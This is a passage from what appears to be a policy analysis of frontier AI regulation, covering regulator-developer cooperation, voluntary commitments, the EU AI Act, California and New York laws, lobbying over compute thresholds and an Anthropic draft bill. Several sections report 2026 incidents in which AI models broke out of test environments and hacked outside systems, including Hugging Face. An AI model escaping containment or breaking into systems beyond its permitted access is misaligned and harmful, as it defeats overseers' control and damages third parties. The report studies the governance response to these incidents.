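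If the agency fines the developer for a flaw the developer volunteered, five flaws are fixed that year instead of four. But if the developer never trusts the agency again, only three are fixed each year after that. If both sides play tit for tat, they take turns punishing each other, and an average of 3.5 flaws are fixed a year.

A developer that cheats can recover more easily, provided the agency forgives. Disclosing costs the developer $4 million during its year of punishment and $2 million a year afterwards, for a total of $12 million at w = 0.8, compared with $15 million if it continued to hide.

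Cooperation can break down for political reasons even when neither side cheats. If a developer sees a 50 percent chance that a new president will abolish the agency within a year, w falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the developer has less to lose by hiding information. Scholz also warns that an agency under public pressure after a disaster may crack down on every company, including those that had cooperated.

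In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite turned this reasoning into a ladder of sanctions. A regulator begins with persuasion and moves up to a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution and finally the loss of a licence. It comes back down when the company cooperates. Most cases should end on the lowest steps because companies know the regulator can move to the higher ones.

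The EU's AI Office has escalating powers of this kind. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes, and fine the developer or have the model taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. California has few options between sending a letter and seeking a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is too small to deter a company with billions in revenue.

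### Asking companies first

Companies may also accept a rule more readily if they were consulted beforehand. Malesky and Taussig tested this in Vietnam, where the labour ministry was drafting a regulation to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals (*Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*).

Starting in October 2014, researchers working with the government-affiliated chamber of commerce visited 1,200 companies, which they had randomly assigned to three groups. A control group of 388 watched a general video about the chamber's work. Another 295 received the draft and watched a video about 11 of its most demanding clauses. The remaining 517 got the same information, and interviewers also asked them how to improve each clause. About 13 months later, chemical safety experts who knew nothing about the experiment's design visited the companies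 and offered a free audit.

Of the 830 companies that took part in the second visit, 38 percent refused to let the expert see the factory or warehouse. The consulted companies were 9.3 percentage points more likely than the control group to let the expert in, while giving companies information alone made no significant difference. If every refusal counts as non-compliance, the consulted companies complied with 42 percent of the relevant clauses and the control group with 36 percent.

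Few of these companies can have complied in return for the ministry taking their advice. Only 28 percent of those consulted made comments specific enough to be useful, and the effect on compliance was larger when Malesky and Taussig excluded that 28 percent. The share of consulted companies saying that officials understood their business well enough to regulate it also rose from 49.8 to 73.4 percent, compared with a rise from 52.4 to 69.2 percent among the others.

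The result on access is firmer than the one on compliance, although Malesky and Taussig hadn't listed access as an outcome in their plan for the experiment. The compliance result holds only if companies that refused access were at most half as likely to comply as those that granted it.

It's also unclear how much of this applies to AI. The Vietnamese companies were mostly small and rarely heard from the government before a rule took effect. OpenAI and Google can expect a meeting about almost any bill, so one more consultation probably means less to them.

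### The promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect the weights, publish safety information, and share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Eleven of the companies published nothing that earned a point for protecting model weights.

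Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the institute, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that they shared non-public information through it.

Two out of 16 is a minimum, because a company that briefed officials privately would score zero. But a company could also earn a point for something it would have done without the promise. Every company described what its models could do, for example, which it also needed to do to sell them. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, so the companies that best kept the promises may have already been doing most of what they promised.

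### Reports under Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 made some of this sharing compulsory. The White House announced in January 2024 that it was using the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety test results and other information to the Commerce Department. That September, the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

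The companies' answers were confidential, so outsiders can't check whether they were complete or on time. But under the order, officials should have heard about xAI's Grok-3 well before the public did. The order covered planned training, and xAI probably trained Grok-3 with well over 10^26 operations. A run of that size takes months, and xAI released the model in February 2025, so it was almost certainly planning or conducting the run while the order was in force.

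xAI was not one of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. A compute threshold could therefore have brought the government information from a leading developer that had promised it nothing. Whether xAI actually reported the run is not public.

Revocation ended the legal duty, but the 2023 commitments formally remained in place, as Wang and colleagues point out. Their survival is more a sign of how little they demanded than of their strength, since a new president has no reason to abolish promises that bind nobody.

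### Letting government testers in

OpenAI and Anthropic committed to more in the agreements they signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, which remained in place after the change of president. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, and that September both companies described continuing work with it and with Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, which the company fixed within one business day.

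This is close to the best outcome in Scholz's game. The company got expert help, the agency got the flaws fixed, and nobody paid a fine. It also shows that a voluntary arrangement can outlast a legal one when both sides benefit. But such testing covers only companies that agree to it, and a company has the least reason to agree when it expects bad results.

Europe's experience in 2026 suggests that a statute doesn't guarantee access. The EU's safety duties had applied since August 2025, although the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. After four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, the Commission still had no access. Among public authorities, only the British institute had tested Mythos directly, and Britain has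 no law that requires developers to give it access.

The British institute already had a team of testers and a relationship with Anthropic. When a Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesperson avoided the question. The Commission also hadn't decided which of its departments or agencies would receive OpenAI's model. A developer worried about hackers might reasonably prefer to deal with one experienced team, whatever its legal duties.

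### Signing the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta refused the code but must still show that it complies with the law, which may mean more work for its lawyers and for the AI Office. This makes a refusal less damaging than under a purely voluntary scheme, where a company that stays out has no obligations to officials. Signing may not reveal much, because several signatories had already published safety frameworks.

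Mätzler, a lawyer for AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August 2026 was "very cooperative." Because Mätzler's clients are developers, this is good evidence that developers found the AI Office easy to deal with, but weaker evidence that they shared much information with it.

### The AI Office starts asking

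The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers about security, outside evaluation of their models, and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

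The second set of requests reveals little about the effect of compute thresholds, because the duty to publish a summary applies to general-purpose models of any size. It does show that the AI Office escalated when companies ignored its informal approaches. It sent the requests after a year of informal talks had got nothing from these 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

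The companies that do have threshold duties received the safety questions and answered them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed this in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had good reason to answer carefully, since a misleading or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

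### The hacking incidents of summer 2026

A harder test of these legal duties had begun in July, when OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests.

Commission officials said both companies had told them before the news became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. Both accounts could be honest, since the officials may not have passed on what they heard. But even if the officials are right, the private warning gained them little time, because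 the companies were about to publish anyway.

By November, the Commission wanted information that the companies had not published. Virkkunen told ECO that developers did report incidents, but that officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. On November 6, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. It received their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

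These follow-up questions are the clearest benefit of the European law so far. Unlike with a blog post, officials choose the subject of a legal request, and the company risks a fine if it leaves something out. Two companies answering within 18 days is a small sample, and their replies are confidential, but no voluntary arrangement gives officials the same power to demand answers.

However, the law may not fully cover these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, a company that contained an escape before it affected the European market might not have to report it, although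 officials would learn a lot from the near miss.

### What California got from SB 53

California's law has an even larger gap. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face fell outside SB 53. Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI could therefore report the attack to the European Union without having to file an incident report with its home state. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

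In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI was presumably already improving its own monitoring, because the attack had happened a month earlier, so the change would mostly have burdened its competitors. Even so, the request seems inconsistent with the idea that developers always resist legal duties to monitor their own models.

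The requirement to publish safety frameworks probably produced little new information, because the major developers already had them, but it made the promises in them riskier. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread an ambiguous passage. Such a dispute could now lead to a penalty, whereas under the 2023 commitments it would have been a matter of reputation. This gives every developer a reason to write its next framework more clearly or to promise less in it.

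Outsiders can't yet judge the incident reports and risk summaries that only officials see. California must publish anonymised figures on incidents once a year, beginning in 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will matter well beyond the state. The state could usefully report how many incidents officials first heard about from someone other than the developer.

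### Compulsory and voluntary sharing compared

| Arrangement | Completeness | Timeliness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments (voluntary) | Public evidence of sharing with the government at 2 of 16 companies | No deadlines | A company could ignore a promise without penalty |
| US and British testing agreements (voluntary) | Direct access to models | Can begin before release | Any company may decline |
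| Executive Order 14110 (10^26) | Reports confidential | Covered planned training | None made public |
| EU AI Act safety duties (10^25) | Incident reports, but no overall picture | Early warning of some incidents; others first appeared in the press | OpenAI and Anthropic answered; Meta refused the code but still has the duties |
| California SB 53 (10^26) | Missed the Hugging Face attack | 15 days for the incidents it covers | None made public |

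The voluntary agreements produced the most detailed information, since a tester who can use a model learns more than an official who reads about it. They also produced it before the public could use the model. Compulsory duties work better when a company refuses to share information. A government that relies on goodwill then has no recourse, while the AI Office could send a second, more pointed set of questions.

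This comparison favours the voluntary agreements somewhat, because the companies that signed them were probably already the most willing to share. OpenAI and Anthropic, which appear in almost every row of the table, signed the 2023 commitments, opened their models to American testers, joined the EU code and reported their incidents. They may have complied with the AI Act because they were used to sharing, not because the law required it. A reluctant company is a better test of a legal duty, so Meta's or xAI's answers to the AI Office would be more informative than Anthropic's, but those answers aren't public.

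### Do companies say less when they have to report?

One objection to compulsory reporting is that it makes companies defensive. Lawyers would take over the drafting, the company would answer only what officials asked, and engineers would stop writing down doubts that could later be used as evidence. If so, a government might learn less from mandatory reports than from friendly conversations.

The European record offers a rough test of whether the threat of fines makes companies secretive, because the duties existed for a year before anyone could be fined for breaking them. If it does, companies' reports should have become less informative after August 2, when fines became possible. Virkkunen's complaint in November that officials lacked the full picture fits this prediction, but she gave another reason for it: companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Companies also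 kept reporting incidents after August 2, so the strong version of the objection, that companies stop being candid once the law compels them to report, looks wrong so far.

These incidents are an easy test for the companies. OpenAI would have struggled to keep the attack on Hugging Face quiet for long, because a hacked business can complain. A company could much more easily hide a worrying result from an internal experiment. The objection may well be right about that kind of information, which none of the public evidence covers.

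Whether a company reports an incident also depends on how officials treat the incidents it reports. Suppose they fine developers for 30 percent of reported incidents, discover 20 percent of hidden ones, and fine every developer they catch. If the fine is the same either way, hiding an incident carries a lower expected fine than reporting it. Officials can reverse this by finding more hidden incidents, fining concealment more heavily, or treating reported incidents more leniently. The AI Office's new channels for whistleblowers and complaints should help it find more hidden incidents.

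The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

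Punishing that failure wouldn't necessarily be a betrayal in Scholz's sense, because a regulator that forgave everything companies confessed to would give them less reason to be careful. But Virkkunen says other developers have had incidents too. If the Commission fines only the two companies that came forward, the next developer with an embarrassing test result will have a good reason to keep it to itself.

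## How developers press governments over where the limit falls

While a compute-threshold bill is still in a legislature, developers can ask for a higher threshold, lighter duties or no law at all. Most of the leading American developers have asked for at least one of these since 2024, and OpenAI has gone from opposing a state law to asking for a stronger one.

### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model and be able to shut it down. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules.

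Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. So did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Most of them objected less to the 10^26 threshold than to the legal consequences of crossing it. Meta worried about liability for what others might do with an open-weight model after its release. OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than a state, should regulate such risks. Investors said the bill would hurt start-ups, although it would have covered only those spending more than $100 million on a model. Their better argument was that if Meta stopped publishing its models, small companies that built products on them would suffer.

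Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it, and in August the legislature made many of the changes Anthropic wanted. The amended bill dropped a planned agency to oversee developers and mostly stopped the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before they caused harm. It required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance," and it exempted companies that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. OpenAI still came out against it about a week after the amendments.

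Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection differed from that of most of the companies, which had complained that the bill did too much. Extending the bill to smaller models would have angered far more companies. The lobbying may still have influenced Newsom more than the reason he gave, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

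### SB 53 and the rewriting of the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but required much less of the companies above it. They would have to publish and report information but would have no general duty to hold back a dangerous model. Late amendments removed a requirement for a yearly outside audit and reserved the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

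Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 (Ticong, 2025, *Anthropic Backs SB 53*). Two business groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it, and three others said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. SB 53 partly met this request by letting developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

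New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way, but after it had passed. The version the legislature approved in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who agreed in December to sign the act only if legislators rewrote it. The rewrite removed the ban on release, cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, and replaced the spending test with a $500 million revenue test.

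Basing the full duties on revenue instead of training spending helped well-funded laboratories that sell very little. A developer that had spent $300 million on training and earned $20 million would have faced all the duties under the June version, but faces only the light ones under the final law. The changes also brought New York's rules close to California's, as companies had asked, and that similarity has some value in itself. However, Hochul kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's.

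Illinois then restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously in May 2026 with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, despite opposition from Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network and other trade groups. Transformer took the endorsements as a sign that the leading companies didn't expect the law to be much of a burden. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging that developers should have to publish safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws.

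In all these disputes, the figure of 10^26 operations barely changed, while the provisions on liability, audits, fines and company size all did. The companies argued mainly about which rules should apply above the threshold, much as encryption companies objected more to key escrow (storing spare keys for government access) than to limits on key length.

### Attempts to override the states

A company can also try to stop states from regulating AI at all. In March 2025, Google and OpenAI each asked the White House for federal protection from state AI rules. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

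Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against this moratorium. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the lobbying angered White House staff, who also complained that the company had hired former Biden officials. According to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*, Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper article that June. He wanted Congress and the White House to write a federal transparency standard instead, and warned that a moratorium without one would leave nobody able to act.

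On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The opposition was less solid than the vote suggests. A compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years had just collapsed, and even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading Senate supporter, then voted to remove it.

President Trump tried again in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, and the team would have to persuade a court that a law was unconstitutional or conflicted with a federal one. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later.

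The Great American AI Act offered federal safety duties in return for three years without state ones. The June 2026 draft kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and exempted any developer with $50 million or less in revenue, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that the act could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption so broad that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. Roll Call reported that the act had also brought Trahan considerable criticism.

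According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later, with four co-sponsors from both parties. Saxena describes the act's obligations as depending on what a system can do, but the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations.

The financial tests changed considerably between the draft and the bill. A developer now counts as "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company that earned $60 million in that period and spent $400 million a year would be large under the bill but not under the state laws. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent $300 million a year on AI would be large only under the state laws. The bill also adds a "very large" tier, with thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10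 billion in spending over the same period. Only developers in this tier would need a federally licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

Another clause lets the official in charge raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. This protects companies from an administration that might lower a threshold to regulate a company it disliked. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so more of the dangerous models may fall below 10^26, and only a new act of Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

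The table lists the main companies' positions. Andreessen Horowitz doesn't train frontier models, but it has been among the most active opponents of state rules.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes in July; cautiously favourable in August | Fought the moratorium from May; endorsed SB 53 in September | Endorsed SB 315 in May; circulated a draft that overrides some state laws by October |
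| OpenAI | Opposed in August | Asked for relief from state laws in March | Endorsed SB 315 in May; asked California to extend SB 53 in August |
| Google | Opposed | Asked for federal pre-emption in March | Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded testing body in July |
| Meta | Opposed | Set up a California campaign group in August | Took back part of its midterm election money by October |
| xAI | Musk supported it in August | Signed the safety chapter of the EU code | Signed the White House accord in September |
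| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Helped launch a national campaign group in August | Its network opposed SB 315 in May |

OpenAI has changed its position the most. On June 2, 2026, 15 months after asking for protection from state laws, it published a plan to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism," according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). By then it already had to follow California's law, so similar national rules would add little burden and might spare it from having to follow a different law in every state.

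Transformer argues that opponents of regulation hurt their own position by keeping Congress from acting. Each year of delay gave the states time to pass stricter laws, and each new state law meant opponents would have to concede more to get a federal deal. Obernolte had offered transparency rules in exchange for a pause on state laws, but after Illinois passed its audit requirement, safety groups were unlikely to accept anything weaker.

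### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies and their investors also spent heavily on the midterm elections. The largest group opposing state AI rules is Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund. It said it had raised more than $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

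Meta put $65 million into politics and then withdrew $25 million, according to the journalist Teddy Schleifer, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. That left $40 million, and on these figures the industry's side still had several times as much money as the safety side. Official filings don't give a complete total for either side, because super PACs have to name their donors to the Federal Election Commission but non-profits such as Public First Action generally don't have to. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also gave money directly to candidates.

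Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes federal pre-emption less likely, since they have been more reluctant than Republicans to accept it. But we can learn very little from the result about whether the AI money worked. Voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party, and campaign groups like to back probable winners. If a group supports 20 candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of winning, about 18 of them will win even if its advertisements change nobody's mind.

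A better test would compare similar candidates in similar districts, only some of whom faced advertising funded by the AI industry. Even that could miss the main effect, which may come before anyone votes. A state legislator who watches a group spend millions against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill. Meta's withdrawal is also hard to interpret. One commentator thezvi quotes took it as evidence that the industry groups were weaker than they had claimed, but a company might take money back for many reasons.

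### The October dispute over 10^25

Anthropic also lobbies Congress directly, and spent more doing so in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and said it put the company's June framework into legal language (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

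Sacks attacked the draft the next day under the heading "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He allowed that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, 24/7 Wall St. reported. But he argued that the draft as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the draft, last edited on September 29, also contains a $500 million revenue test. The revenue test matters more to start-ups than the compute threshold does. In the June framework, a developer that exceeded 10^25 FLOP had no duties unless it also met a revenue or research-spending test. The revenue figure rises with inflation. If the draft combines its two tests in the same way, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would have no duties, however large its model, unless its research budget was also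 very large.

Sacks would have a better case if the revenue test only separated light duties from heavy ones, as it does in the state laws, because every developer above 10^25 would then have some duties. But the top of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2028 is 306 models over 10^25. Even if each came from a different Californian start-up, the law would not cover most of the state's technology companies. The number of Californian developers would be lower than 306, since large companies account for several models each and some developers are Chinese or European.

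Sacks's "eventually" is more reasonable over a longer period. If chip prices keep falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a training run of 10^25 operations will cost about $1.4 million in seven years, which many start-ups could afford. Critics of the draft found that it gave the government almost no power to write or update rules, so a threshold of 10^25 might stay in place until Congress amended it. The danger to small companies would come from a low, fixed threshold without a revenue test.

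Choosing 10^25 over 10^26 matters most to companies that have more than $500 million in revenue and have trained a model above 10^25 but none above 10^26. Many of the models between the two thresholds belong to leading developers that would be covered anyway, so the lower threshold probably adds a modest number of fairly rich companies. They can afford an audit, but they might reasonably ask why a law about the frontier applies to them.

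### The opposite complaint

People who wanted stricter regulation disliked the draft even more than Sacks did. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who helped develop the case for entity-based regulation, called it "astonishingly bad," according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. These critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own June proposals, as the table does. The table's information on the draft comes mainly from Stanciuc and from Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and its information on the June framework comes from Anthropic (2026).

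| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Outside evaluators | Suggests exploring licences, ratings and random assignment | The Commerce Department licenses those who assess the largest developers | Register with the Commerce Department, with no licence |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Lists several options, including direct agency powers | Gives the government power to halt deployment | A federal court decides, at the Commerce Department's request |
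| Updating the rules | Yearly review of who is covered | Officials write detailed rules and may raise thresholds | Officials can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State laws | Override them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides the state frontier laws | Overrides those laws and limits states' power to suspend a model |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A developer could then choose the evaluator that asks the fewest questions, a problem Anthropic called "evaluator shopping" in June.

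The rules for stopping a model worried critics more. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a judge who owed no deference to its experts or to the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the rules did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The risk would also have to be imminent and as severe as California's definition of catastrophic risk requires. If a department expert put the chance of such a disaster within a year at 5 percent, many people would want to stop the model, but a judge might not call the danger imminent.

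Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the criticism within days. In the response, which thezvi reproduces, Cimino described the draft as a starting point for discussion and said it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Some members of Congress would not support a safety law unless it limited regulation elsewhere. The draft also went beyond California's law in places. It would let a court halt a model that a company was using only internally, and it would require developers to report a model that broke out of containment and got into outside systems. California's law had not covered such an incident in July. Anthropic promised to rewrite the pre-emption clause so that states kept a larger role, and said proposals on evaluators would follow.

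The draft also competed with a separate bill on catastrophic risks that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had written, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

### Testing the capture charge

Sacks was questioning Anthropic's motives by May 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He accepted that the dangers Anthropic described were worth worrying about, but suspected the company of exaggerating them to serve an agenda. By October he was calling that agenda regulatory capture.

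A company that wanted regulation to hold back smaller rivals would ask for a threshold low enough to cover them, few exemptions, and duties that cost a small company as much as a large one. A company that sincerely wanted common rules would support exempting firms that pose little danger, accept strict enforcement against itself by people it hadn't chosen, and let officials tighten the rules as models improved.

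Much of Anthropic's record is consistent with both principle and self-interest. It fought the 2025 moratorium even though this somewhat strained its relations with the White House, which looks principled, but a company that hoped to benefit from state laws would also have wanted to keep them. Supporting SB 53 required little of Anthropic because it already published a safety framework. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pressed for a single federal review that would bind all their rivals. A company could want such a review either to establish common rules or to slow down a competitor.

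The exemptions in Anthropic's June framework are more informative, and they count against Sacks. The framework exempts developers with little revenue and modest research budgets, and its fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. A company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to propose those terms.

The draft's enforcement provisions count against Anthropic because they would benefit a large developer. They would allow evaluators to work without licences, set a high bar for stopping a model and include no power to update the rules. Hashim thinks the company put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. If so, this would be a different kind of capture from the one Sacks describes, because Anthropic would benefit from being weakly supervised.

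A more sympathetic explanation is that Anthropic had good reason to fear giving officials another way to stop its work, because the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June. Even Bullock, who preferred the FRONTIER Act, told thezvi's readers that its rule-making and emergency powers were the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. Fear of the president would explain why the draft requires a court order, but not why it stops state courts from suspending a dangerous model or lets evaluators certify themselves.

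The charge of regulatory capture also applies to companies that oppose regulation. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, and Meta had its own models to protect when it fought SB 1047. If capture means shaping rules to suit oneself, it includes getting a duty removed as well as getting one imposed on a rival.

Amodei's November proposals would give the government much that the September draft did not, including licensed testers, power to block models and room for stricter state laws. The proposals are still only an essay, so the revised bill will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants. If the bill contains those provisions and the company keeps lobbying for them when Congress offers something weaker, the charge of regulatory capture will be hard to sustain.

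## How the US government presses developers outside threshold laws

Anthropic drafted its bill during a conflict with the federal government that officials had started without using an AI law. In 2026, officials used laws on military purchasing, exports and consumer protection against leading developers, and in one case they simply made a request.

| Episode | Power used | What officials wanted | What the company did | Position by December 2026 |
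|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic, from February | Two procurement laws on supply-chain risk | Permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude | Refused, then sued | One court struck down most of the measures; another upheld a narrower exclusion, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 to July 1 | Export controls | No access for foreign nationals | Withdrew both models for everyone | The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 |
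| GPT-5.6, June 25 to July 9 | None cited | Release to a small group first | Agreed | OpenAI released the model widely on July 9 |
| Federal Trade Commission, October | Subpoenas | Documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy | No public reply | The inquiry continues |

### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the terms governing the Pentagon's use of Claude prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce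 these terms and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the models.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

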